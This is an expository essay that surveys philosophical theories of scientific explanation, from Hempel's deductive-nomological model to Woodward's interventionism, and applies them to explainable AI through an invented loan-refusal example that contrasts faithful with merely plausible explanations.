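# What an Explanation Is: Philosophical Norms, Human Judgement and the Design of Explainable Systems

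## What is the difference between asking what an explanation should be and asking what people take it to be?

An explanation is an answer to the question of why something happened or why it is so. Philosophers of science have spent much of the last century trying to say what an answer must be like to count as an explanation. Psychologists have studied which answers people give and which ones satisfy them. Banks and hospitals now use software to make or support decisions about people, and researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) build methods for telling those people why the software produced its results.

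Anyone who builds a method for explaining AI systems needs some idea of what a good explanation is. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences, and criticized most explainable AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions instead. He proposed starting from how people explain things to each other, whereas a philosopher might have started from the conditions that an explanation has to meet. These starting points can lead a designer to different systems.

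### Why-questions and their parts

One can explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why a decision was right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out, the main philosophical theories never tried to capture all these uses of "explain". They deal with why single events or regular patterns in nature occur. Most of them also assume that an explanation must do more than state truths. A field guide, for example, may describe a bird accurately in every detail without explaining anything about how the species develops or behaves.

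Two terms come from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper shaped most of the later debate. The *explanandum* is the thing that needs explaining, and the *explanans* is whatever someone offers to explain it. If the police say a car crashed because the driver was speeding and the road was icy, the crash is the explanandum, and the speed and the ice together are the explanans.

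In most why-questions, the speaker leaves part of the question unsaid. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of a warped electrical conductor. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "why this one, when the one next to it is straight?" or "why now, when it was straight before?" A good answer to one question may be useless for the other. The alternative in a question of the form "why this rather than that?" is the *contrast case* (Miller and others call it a foil). Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the eight legs explain the label, since beetles have six. The legs don't explain why the label was "spider" rather than "octopus". The right answer to that question is that the program only sorts arthropods, so "octopus" was not an available label.

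### Standards and practice

A *normative theory of explanation* sets out the conditions an explanation ought to meet, whether or not people's explanations meet them. A *descriptive theory of explanation* describes what people produce, accept and prefer as explanations. In *James Woodward*, a review of the philosopher's attempt to join the two kinds of theory, Fischer (2023) similarly distinguishes how we ought to reason about causes from how we actually do.

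Most of the classic philosophical theories are normative in this sense. According to the encyclopedia, they try to describe a correct explanation, one whose explanans is true (or at least well confirmed) and stands in the right relation to the explanandum. An explanation can be correct even if a given audience doesn't find it explanatory. General relativity explains why the sun bends starlight, and on the classic view that explanation is not defective if only physicists understand the field equations.

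Descriptive work needs a different kind of evidence. *Explanation*, a review by the psychologist Lombrozo of research that connects philosophy and psychology, describes a study in which James Overton searched 781 articles from the journal *Science*. More than 45 percent contained "explain" or a close variant and more than 90 percent contained "because", both well above the rates in samples of English literature and news reports. This is decent evidence that scientists care about explaining, or at least that they write as if they do. It does not show whether any of the explanations in those articles was correct, and counting words in more articles would not help, because correctness depends on what the words report.

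That people reason in a certain way does not imply that they ought to, which Fischer raises as the obvious worry about any attempt to derive standards from psychology. A standard can also be right even if nobody meets it. The two kinds of theory need not conflict, though. People may well prefer certain explanations *because* those explanations have the features that philosophers recommend, and the encyclopedia cites experiments that suggest this, but researchers have to show it case by case.

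A theory of explanation is normative in the sense used here because it sets a standard for explanations, even if their topic is morally neutral, such as the orbit of Mars. Logic is normative in the same way. It sets out which inferences are valid, and a person who draws an invalid one has made a mistake, but not a moral one. Writers on ethics use the phrase "normative explanation" differently, to pick out explanations by their topic, such as why an act is wrong, why a promise binds or why some fact is a reason to act. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) follows that usage.

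One source of such standards is the purpose of explaining. Lombrozo argues that if explaining serves some function, we can ask what would serve it best and judge what people and scientists do against the answer. She adds that explanations probably have several functions, which can compete, so the best explanation for persuading someone may not be the best one for predicting what will happen next.

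### Three questions that look like one

Someone who says "That's a bad explanation" may mean that it isn't an explanation at all, that it is one but is too long or too narrow to be useful, or that nobody will believe it. These complaints raise three separate questions: what counts as an explanation, what makes one explanation better than another, and what people accept as an explanation. Only the third question is purely descriptive. Answering the first two requires a standard, although findings about people may be relevant to what that standard should be.

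Writers on XAI often treat these two questions as one because they want explanations that work on an audience. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good AI explanation as one that fits well with the recipient's mental model, meaning the picture they already have of the system. Taken by itself, this audience-based definition could count a mistaken explanation as good because it fits a recipient's mistaken picture.

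*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours "pragmatic" theories, on which a correct explanation is not necessarily a good one, because listeners differ in what they already know. It concedes that these theories have a difficult problem, because a wildly inaccurate explanation might be useful, depending on the goal. If the goal were merely to get more cancer doctors to trust a diagnostic program, a hypnotic story would do. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep the three questions separate, since a designer who has checked only that people accept an explanation does not yet know whether it is correct.

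### A refused loan

An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its model has two inputs, income and debt, both in thousands of euros. It computes

score = income − 2 × debt

and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Her score is 40 − 30 = 10, and the model refuses her. Typical applicants also have an income of 40, but their debt is only 5, so they score 30.

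She asks, "Why was I refused?" The lender could reply in any of these ways:

- It could give her the full formula and the threshold.
- It could say, "You missed a payment."
- It could say, "Your debt is 15, and at 10 you would have been approved."

The formula is accurate and complete. She can use it to derive her refusal from her two figures, and to work out the result for any other applicant. Deriving a particular outcome from a general rule is close to what Hempel thought an explanation should be. But the formula gives her income the same prominence as her debt, although her income is exactly the same as everyone else's. She may reasonably feel that she was given a general procedure instead of an answer to her question. This model is also tiny compared with modern machine-learning systems. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the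 Black Box* that the internal state of such a system can consist of millions of interconnected variables, and conveying that to a layperson in a usable form is extremely hard.

If she really did miss a payment last spring, the lender's sentence is true of her. It is also short, names a single event, and matches what many people already believe about how lenders decide. It is still the wrong answer, because the model has no input for payment history, and her score would be 10 even without the missed payment. A statement can therefore be true of the right person and still fail to explain what it seems to explain.

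The reply about her debt is also accurate, because with a debt of 10 her score would be 40 − 20 = 20, which is just enough. It is longer than the false reply but still one sentence, and it gives her something she can act on. It also fits the contrasts she most likely has in mind. If she is asking why the model refused her when it approves typical applicants, debt is the only possible answer, since nothing else differs between them. If she is asking why it refused her rather than approving her, debt is one of several good answers, since an income of 50 with the same debt, or an income of 44 with a debt of 12, would also have given her a score of 20.

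The reply's omissions can hurt her. If she pays her debt down to 10 over two years while her income slips to 38, her score will be 18 and the model will refuse her again. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. She would be right with some models, but with others a formally correct explanation would mislead her, and she cannot tell from the explanation which kind the bank has.

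In principle, then, an explanation's appeal need not match its accuracy. The applicant who finds the missed payment convincing is hypothetical, but there is experimental evidence that something similar happens with real users. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a study in which people learned about a Social Security problem from a software agent. Some of them got "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but carry no useful information. Users reported satisfaction with these too, and satisfaction was only weakly correlated with scores on a test of what they had learned. The users were novices learning from an expert system, so the result may not apply to people who know the domain.

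### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

Researchers who work on explainable systems have their own terms for this distinction. A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what produced a system's output. A *plausible explanation* is one that its audience finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to stop conflating the two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, worse than one nobody would believe. The warning still applies to language models, which write fluent reasons for their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these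 reasons can persuade a reader and still miss what influenced the output.

In the loan case, the formula is faithful, though perhaps not very plausible to a layperson. The missed payment is plausible but unfaithful. The reply about debt is faithful but incomplete, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a principle for comparing these degrees, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose a neighbour has an income of 60 and a debt of 15. Someone who has the formula computes 30 and correctly predicts approval. Someone who heard only about the missed payment will look at the neighbour's payment record, which has no bearing on the result. Someone who heard "at 10 you would have been approved" may take 10 for a general ceiling on debt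 and wrongly predict a refusal.

Describing a model faithfully is also different from defending it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) distinguishes why a system behaved as it did from why that behaviour is correct. If the lender replied that heavy borrowers default more often, it would be justifying the rule. Even if the claim were true, the applicant would still not know what had produced her score.

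A *post-hoc explanation* is one made after the output by a method separate from the model that produced it. Nobody needs such a method for a formula with two terms, but with a very large model there may be little alternative. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, depending on the method. A clerk who had never seen the lender's formula could feed the model lower and lower debts until it approved, and would arrive at the correct figure of 10. By contrast, Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. If many of those examples mentioned missed payments, the component might well produce that reply here, and nothing in its training would have tied its words to the model's inputs.

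Two kinds of explanation are especially common in this field. A *feature attribution* is a score for each input's contribution to the output. For example, measured against a typical applicant, this applicant's income contributes 0 and her debt contributes −20. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the input that would alter the output, as the reply about her debt does. Wachter and colleagues brought counterfactual explanations into the debate about European data-protection law. They acknowledged that "explanation" in the existing literature usually meant an attempt to convey a system's internal state or logic. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. They still proposed counting it as an explanation because it can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

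## What conditions have philosophers set for an explanation?

Wachter and colleagues accepted counterfactuals as explanations because of what they let a person do. Most philosophers of science have instead looked for a relation between the explanans (what explains) and the explanandum (what is explained) that holds whether or not the explanation helps anybody. Since 1948 they have proposed a series of models, each a list of conditions for an explanation. Most of the later models began as repairs to an earlier one, after somebody found a case that met all its conditions but explained nothing.

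### Deriving the event from a law

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts from everyday examples in physics. In one, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. The mercury then heats up and rises, because it expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines facts about the particular situation, such as the glass tube and the hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat. Together, the facts and laws imply that the mercury will first fall and then rise.

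Hempel and Oppenheim turned this pattern into the *deductive-nomological* (DN) model ("nomological" means, roughly, "having to do with laws"). It has four conditions:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the derivation needs it.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The statements in the explanans are true.

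The third condition adds little, because an explanans that implies something observable is already testable. The fourth requires the explanans to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support it, but then an account could be a correct explanation for fifty years and stop being one when new evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct.

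The model was attractive partly because it didn't rely on the notion of cause. Empiricists like Hempel distrusted such notions until someone had defined them in terms of observable regularities, so he couldn't simply say that to explain an event is to give its cause. Logical deduction seemed safer, and he hoped that laws would turn out to be regularities of a special sort.

On the DN model, explanations are worth wanting because they show that, given the laws and the circumstances, the event was to be expected. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened. On their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event. Many everyday explanations do not meet this standard. For example, "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed"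 would not have let anyone predict the accident, since it gives no law and only some of the conditions.

Hempel found no satisfactory way to distinguish laws from generalizations that merely happen to be true, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no later proposal has won general acceptance. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular gas expanded. Hempel's own example, "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", may be just as true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald. The problem is worse outside physics, since biologists explain a great deal with Mendel's law of segregation, which has known exceptions.

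A lender that followed the DN model would send the refused applicant an argument, with its scoring rule and her two figures as premises and the refusal as the conclusion. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but it is less clear that the scoring rule is a law, since it concerns a single firm and holds only until someone edits the software. Still, it isn't an accidental generalisation like the baldness of the school board, because it would also have determined the outcome for anyone else who had applied. A strict reader of Hempel might say that she has no DN explanation, while a more lenient reader would say that the full formula is what she should get.

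### Flagpoles and birth-control pills

Suppose a flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that relates them gives a good DN explanation of the shadow. But the same law, written as h = s × tan θ, also lets us derive the pole's height from its shadow. This second derivation meets all four conditions too, yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the debate, gives the natural diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

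The loan formula can also be solved for her debt, which equals (income − score) / 2, or (40 − 10) / 2 = 15. But nobody would say that she owes 15,000 euros because she scored 10.

Other cases show that we can predict an event without explaining it. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, since a drop in air pressure produces both. Salmon also points to the mariners who, long before Newton, could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but couldn't explain them.

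Salmon's best-known counterexample concerns John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No male who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The generalization is true, and the derivation is valid and uses it, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. It is easy to construct similar arguments. If the refused applicant owns a cat, the lender could truthfully say that its model refuses every cat owner with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, even though owning a cat is irrelevant to the refusal.

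Hempel answered that these cases raise only practical issues, since an explanation may be useless to everyone and still be an explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* calls this reply cogent, but notes that virtually everyone who tried to improve on Hempel's theory accepted the criticisms anyway. That is understandable, because if the letter about the cat really explains the refusal, learning that something is an explanation tells us much less than we had hoped.

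The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an explanation needs no law. Suppose you reach for a dictionary, your knee hits the table, and the ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. You can completely explain what happened to the carpet without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "my knee caused it" tacitly claims that some law connects knocks of this kind with spills. Without that claim, he thought, we would know only that the spill followed the knock. Scriven allowed that one might cite a law to *justify* an explanation if somebody challenged it, but he denied that the explanation was incomplete without it.

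Hempel's reply assumes that a causal claim is ultimately a claim about a regularity. But the flagpole and the pills show that a regularity can connect two things without the one we cite explaining the other. So even if a hidden law connects knees and ink bottles, "caused" must mean more than that such a law exists.

### When the law gives only a probability

Many scientific generalizations hold only for the most part. Hempel proposed a second model for them, the *inductive-statistical* (IS) model. Suppose a patient with a streptococcus infection takes penicillin and recovers quickly, as do a proportion *r* of such patients, where *r* is close to 1. We can't deduce from these premises that this patient would recover, but they make it highly probable, and Hempel counted that as an explanation. On his model, premises that give the recovery only a low probability don't explain it.

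Salmon describes a difficulty that Hempel himself noticed. Some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin, and if our patient has one of them, the probability of a quick recovery after treatment may be close to zero. We then have one argument with true premises that strongly supports recovery, and another with true premises that strongly supports the opposite. Deductive arguments don't have this problem, because a valid argument stays valid however many premises we add. Hempel's solution was the requirement of *maximal specificity*. Roughly, if what we know places the patient in a narrower group with a different probability of recovery, the explanation has to use that probability. The drawback is that whether a statistical explanation is acceptable then depends on what people know at the time.

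Paresis, a late form of syphilis, is a more serious counterexample. It occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and only about 25 percent of them develop it, so the better prediction for any given untreated patient is that it will not occur. Yet when a patient does develop paresis, we explain it by the untreated syphilis. If an explanation must make its outcome highly probable, this one fails. Explaining lung cancer by smoking fails the same condition, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, forty years of smoking two packs a day doesn't make the disease probable. Kitcher, a philosopher of science, lists unlikely events among the main problems for Hempel's approach, along with historical narratives that seem to explain although nobody can derive their outcomes from general laws.

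One could defend Hempel by supposing that further, unknown conditions determine which patients get paresis. Such conditions may exist, but a theory of explanation that needs this defence every time assumes that every event has a determining cause, which modern physics makes unlikely.

Salmon gave up the idea that an explanation is an argument. An irrelevant premise does no harm to an argument, whereas it ruins an explanation, so he thought that the two must answer to different standards. In his *statistical-relevance* (SR) model, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a population A if

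P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

that is, if knowing C changes the probability of B. For men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with the pills and zero without them, so the pills are irrelevant. To explain an outcome, one divides the population into groups with different probabilities, until no further factor makes a difference. One then states the overall probability, the probability in each group and the group to which the case belongs.

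On Salmon's account, an explanation need not make the outcome highly probable. Untreated syphilis explains paresis because it raises the chance of paresis from zero to about a quarter. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same information can explain opposite outcomes. If treated patients with a non-resistant strain have a 0.2 chance of a quick recovery, the same facts explain why one patient recovered quickly and why another did not. This may be right if the process is truly a matter of chance, since nothing further distinguishes the two patients.

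The statistical relevance (SR) model failed because different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. If instead the barometer affected the air pressure, and the pressure then caused the storm, the pattern of correlations could be identical. In both arrangements the reading and the storm are correlated, and the correlation disappears once we hold the pressure fixed, so we can't tell which arrangement we have by dividing cases into groups.

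### Following the causes

By 1984 Salmon had decided that statistics were only part of an explanation, and that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it. His *causal-mechanical* model defines a causal process as one that can carry a mark. A moving baseball is a causal process because if you scuff it, the scuff travels with it. A moving shadow is what Salmon called a pseudo-process, because if you change its shape at one point, the change does not travel on with it unless you keep making it. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both come away changed, like two cars that dent each other. An explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to an event, and may also describe the ones that make it up.

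To argue that explanation requires causes, Salmon imagined a demon that knows every law and the exact initial state of the universe, and so can predict everything. Under Hempel's model, the demon would have nothing left to learn. Salmon held that it would still lack scientific understanding, because it couldn't tell a real causal process from a mere succession, such as a searchlight beam sweeping across the sky.

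In 1995 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed that Salmon's model does not separate the relevant features of a causal process from the irrelevant ones. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, it passes on both momentum and a smudge of chalk. The ball carries both across the table, so it passes Salmon's test on either count. Only the momentum explains where the next ball goes, but the model gives no basis for citing it and ignoring the chalk. John Jones's pills raise the same problem, because they dissolve and enter his bloodstream through a chain of causal processes. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested combining causal processes with statistical relevance, but he did not work this out in detail.

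Large systems pose a separate problem. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and nobody can trace them all. Even a complete trace would not show that countless other paths would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, a log of every operation in the lender's processor on the day of the refusal would contain the cause but would not help the applicant find it.

### Many facts from few patterns

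Michael Friedman (in 1974) and Philip Kitcher (most fully in 1989) kept Hempel's idea that explanations are derivations, but looked to unification for what his account lacked. Newton brought falling apples and orbiting planets under the same laws, and Maxwell did something similar for electricity and magnetism. These theories seem to explain *because* they unify, leaving us with fewer facts that we must simply accept.

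Kitcher pointed out technical faults in Friedman's version before offering his own. Kitcher's version counts argument patterns, which are arguments with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, one fills in "Organisms homozygous for A develop P" by replacing A with the name of a gene variant and P with the name of a trait. The best system of beliefs derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns and tightly restricts what may fill the blanks. A derivation is an explanation if its pattern belongs to that system.

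Kitcher solves the flagpole problem by comparing systems of explanation. We normally explain the size of a thing by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. That pattern works for flagpoles, mountains and stars. If we add a second pattern, which derives the sizes of things from their shadows, we gain no new conclusions. If we use the shadow pattern instead, we can no longer explain the sizes of things that cast no shadow. Either change makes the system worse, so the shadow doesn't explain the pole. Kitcher deliberately left causes out of this solution, because he held that our causal judgements come from our attempts to unify and have no independent standing.

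Kitcher's unificationist account has trouble explaining why earlier events explain later ones and not the reverse. Newton's mechanics works equally well in both directions of time, so we can derive a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week earlier or a week later. Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that derivations from later positions use the same laws and the same sorts of premises as derivations from earlier ones, so they are just as unified. Most people would still say that only the earlier positions explain the eclipse. A unificationist could reply that fundamental physics contains no such distinction and that we should stop drawing it. Kitcher cannot easily say this, because he set out to recover our ordinary causal judgements, including this one.

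### Explanations as answers

For van Fraassen the search had gone wrong at the start. In van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin with questions. A why-question has three parts:

- the *topic*, which is the explanandum;
- the *contrast class*, which is the topic together with the alternatives to it that the questioner has in mind;
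- the *relevance relation*, which is the kind of connection that an answer must have to the topic, such as being its cause or its function.

Context determines the topic of a why-question (the fact to be explained), the alternatives to it, and what counts as a relevant answer. A good answer is true and favours the topic over the alternatives, which must be false. It should also do better than other available answers. The people asking and answering judge all this against the background theory they accept.

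Van Fraassen introduces his account with a story. A guest complains about the long shadow that a tower casts over his host's terrace. The host says that the shadow is long because the tower is high, and that he made the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 in the year he built it. A maid later tells the guest that the host built the tower where he had killed the woman he loved, and made it high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. In her account, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. Van Fraassen takes this to show that the direction of explanation can change with the context.

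Critics reply that, on the maid's account, the host's *wish* for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and that he had this wish before he built the tower. This seems right, because the tower would be just as tall if clouds had covered the sun every evening after it was built.

Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, object more generally that Van Fraassen puts no limit on what can serve as a relevance relation. If one defined a relation of "astral influence" between the positions of the planets and the time of a person's death, the planets would then explain the death. Any truth could explain any other. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. The obvious defence of this kind is that present-day science doesn't recognize astral influence, so a scientific context excludes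 it. But then a scientific explanation is anything that uses relations scientists now approve of, which gives no guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something.

People's interests affect which questions they ask, and Hempel could accept this without changing his model. The controversial claim is that their interests also affect whether a given answer explains, even once the question is completely fixed.

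On van Fraassen's account, the lender in the loan case would have to find out which contrast the applicant has in mind before replying. If she is comparing herself with typical applicants, the lender should cite her debt. The right answer also depends on the relevance relation. "People with large debts default more often" doesn't tell her what the model computed her score from, but it may be a good answer if she is asking what the rule is for.

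The missed payment illustrates the objection. Suppose she and the clerk both believe that lenders punish missed payments. Given that belief, the missed payment seems to favour refusal, and neither of them has any reason to reject it as an answer. Ruling it out requires facts about how the software works, which don't depend on what either of them believes.

### Mechanisms

Biology has few laws, and many philosophers of the life sciences have concluded that explanation there doesn't depend on them. The "new mechanists", among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism that produces it, meaning an organized system whose parts work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a nerve impulse, which a mechanistic explanation would account for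 by citing the structure of the cell membrane, its ion channels, the ions on either side and the steps by which the channels open and close. By this standard, a randomized trial may establish that a drug cures a disease without explaining how.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a mathematical model of the nerve impulse, gave a role to the opening and closing of channels without specifying the molecular machinery, so Craver called it a "mechanism sketch". Others think that leaving details out can improve an explanation. Tobacco smoke contains many carcinogens, each of which makes a difference to only some cases of lung cancer, whereas smoking makes a difference to nearly all of them. Replacing "smoking" with a single chemical would give a more detailed explanation of fewer cases. Craver and David Kaplan have tried to say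 how much detail is enough, but it is hard to state a rule that requires molecular detail without also requiring quantum mechanics.

Mechanisms may not account for every explanation. In Marc Lange's example, a parent can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, and it would be strange to look for a mechanism. A bigger problem for mechanists is that the parts of a mechanism act on one another, so an account of mechanisms seems to need an account of causation. Stuart Glennan tries to define causation in terms of mechanisms, while Craver borrows his account of causation from James Woodward.

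### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward's *interventionist account*, which he set out in a book of 2003, begins with experiments. An *intervention* is a change made to one variable alone, so that any effect on another must run through it. C causes E if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E, or at least change E's probability. To explain why E has a certain value, one needs:

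- a true causal generalization E = f(C), which says how E depends on C;
- the actual value of C, from which, together with the generalization, the value of E follows.

The generalization must also correctly describe how E would have differed if C had taken other values. In Woodward's terms, an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, the electric field around a long, evenly charged wire has strength λ / (2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive this from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire. They can use the same law to work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because painting the wire would not change the field.

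The old counterexamples now look easy to resolve. If you make the flagpole longer, its shadow gets longer, but if you change the shadow with a lamp, the pole stays the same. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. John Jones won't get pregnant if he stops taking birth control pills. Treating syphilis in time lowers the chance of paresis from about 25 percent to zero, so the syphilis explains the paresis even though the paresis was unlikely.

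Woodward also doesn't require an explanation to include laws, at least in Hempel's sense. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far you stretch it, but this is true only until you stretch it too far. Woodward calls a generalization *invariant* over the range of interventions for which it stays true, and he holds that it must be invariant over some range to explain anything. Newton's law of gravitation is invariant over a much wider range than Hooke's law, but both can explain.

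The lender's rule no longer has to be a law. It is enough that the rule stays true when an applicant's income or debt changes. An interventionist lender might write: "You scored 10 and needed 20. Each extra thousand of income adds one point, and each extra thousand of debt takes away two." The applicant can also work out from this what a fall in her income would do, which she could not do from the shorter reply about her debt. The missed payment and the cat are not part of the explanation, because changing either one alone would leave her score at 10. Her score doesn't explain her debt, because she would still owe 15,000 euros if someone typed a different score into the lender's records.

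A lender following Hempel's account and one following Woodward's would both send the formula, or something close to it, but only Woodward's account gives the lender a principled reason to leave the cat out of the letter.

An explanation has greater *explanatory depth* when it answers more of these questions about its explanandum. In Galileo's law, the speed of a body falling from rest is gt, where t is the time and g is a number the law leaves unexplained. Newton's theory shows that g depends on the mass of the earth and the distance from its centre. It explains the fall more deeply because we can also use it to work out how fast the body would have fallen on a heavier planet. The lender's threshold of 20, like Galileo's g, is an unexplained number in the formula. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold whenever it has more money to lend. An explanation that included this would be deeper,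 since she could learn from it that the model would have approved her in a quarter with a threshold of 10.

An explanation can cover more cases without being deeper in this sense. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, the combination applies to more things than either law does, but we learn no more from it about the pressure of a gas than we did from Boyle's law. Likewise, the applicant's explanation gets no deeper if she learns that five other lenders use the same formula.

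Other philosophers measure depth differently. Elliott Sober has argued that lower-level details always make an explanation objectively better, even if people find it less illuminating. Michael Strevens starts with the physics of an event and removes most of the detail, keeping only what the event needs, provided that the remaining possibilities are physically alike. If a rock breaks a window, its exact weight affects *how* the glass shatters but not *whether* it does, so an explanation of the breakage should omit the exact weight. A rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but Strevens won't combine them in one explanation because they are physically too different.

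Critics of Woodward say that his own test leads towards Sober's conclusion. A description of every transistor in the lender's computer would answer more questions about what might have been different than the formula does, including what would have happened if a transistor had failed. If depth is just the number of such questions answered, the transistor description is the deeper explanation. One possible reply is that, once we know the applicant's income and debt, facts about the transistors normally tell us nothing more about whether the model will refuse her. Philosophers are still discussing whether that makes it legitimate to leave the transistors out. Critics also ask what makes an intervention "possible", since the moon explains the tides even though nobody can move it.

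### Facts or representations

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing an explanation is. On the *ontic view*, which Salmon defended and Craver has taken up, explanations are things or structures in the world. On the *epistemic view*, they are representations of the world, such as arguments, models or texts. Hempel and Oppenheim explicitly take the epistemic view, because they define the explanandum as the *sentence* that describes the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself.

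For an ontic theorist, the explanation of the refusal is her debt of 15 and the computation that took it as input. That explanation would exist even if nobody had written her a letter, and the letter only reports it, well or badly. For an epistemic theorist, the explanation is the letter itself, or the argument in it.

Both views have some support. We naturally say that the explanation of the tides was there for Newton to find, which fits the ontic view that explanations are facts in the world. But we also call explanations simple, valid or idealized, and it makes little sense to call the tides valid. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without describing the paths of its molecules, so the explanation omits details that are present in the gas. Strevens even allows explanations to include false statements, as long as they concern details that make no difference to the event, but a fact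 cannot be false.

This dispute is partly about a word. If we use "explanation" for the letter and "what explains the refusal" for the fact, both sides can agree that the letter about the missed payment is defective, because an epistemic theorist may also demand truth, as Hempel and Oppenheim did. A substantive disagreement about detail may remain. If the explanation is the mechanism itself, omitting any relevant part seems to make the text fall short, whereas someone who thinks of explanations as representations can more easily regard the omission as part of explaining well.

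The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "epistemic" in a different debate, about whether the unobservable things an explanation mentions, such as atoms or genes, must exist or whether it is enough that talking about them helps us organize our experience. Neither version of the epistemic view implies that an explanation must make anyone feel that they understand, and Hempel thought such feelings were irrelevant.

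### In what sense these are norms

Each of these models is normative to the extent that it sets conditions a proposed explanation can fail to meet. Hempel and Oppenheim defended their demand for truth by appealing to "sound common usage". The pills count against Hempel because most people judge that they don't explain anything, and Salmon rejects the backwards flagpole derivation because few people would accept it. Philosophers have repeatedly rejected proposed conditions because of judgements about particular cases. In this respect, the theories resemble descriptions of how people, or at least philosophers, use the word "explain".

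But philosophers sometimes let a theory overrule ordinary judgements about what counts as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim held that a burst tyre does not fully explain a crash, even though drivers may say it does. Salmon kept his model although he knew many people would find it strange for the same facts to explain both a recovery and a failure to recover.

Strevens calls his theory descriptive, but it shows how hard it is to separate describing explanations from judging them. Biologists use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies. By Strevens's standard, such explanations are not very deep taken by themselves, because the two pairs of animals have so little in common physically. Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use the equations seem quite satisfied with them. One could reply that they *ought* to be less satisfied, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia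 of Philosophy observes, the theory is then no longer merely descriptive.

Philosophers' judgements about explanations often concern everyday matters. Hempel could have dismissed Scriven's ink bottle example as unrelated to science, but he didn't, because he and most of his critics assumed that scientific and ordinary explanations share a structure. They also assumed that one model would fit physics, biology and history. If ordinary explanations can refute a theory of scientific explanation, it matters whether philosophers' judgements about them are typical and whether such judgements are good evidence.

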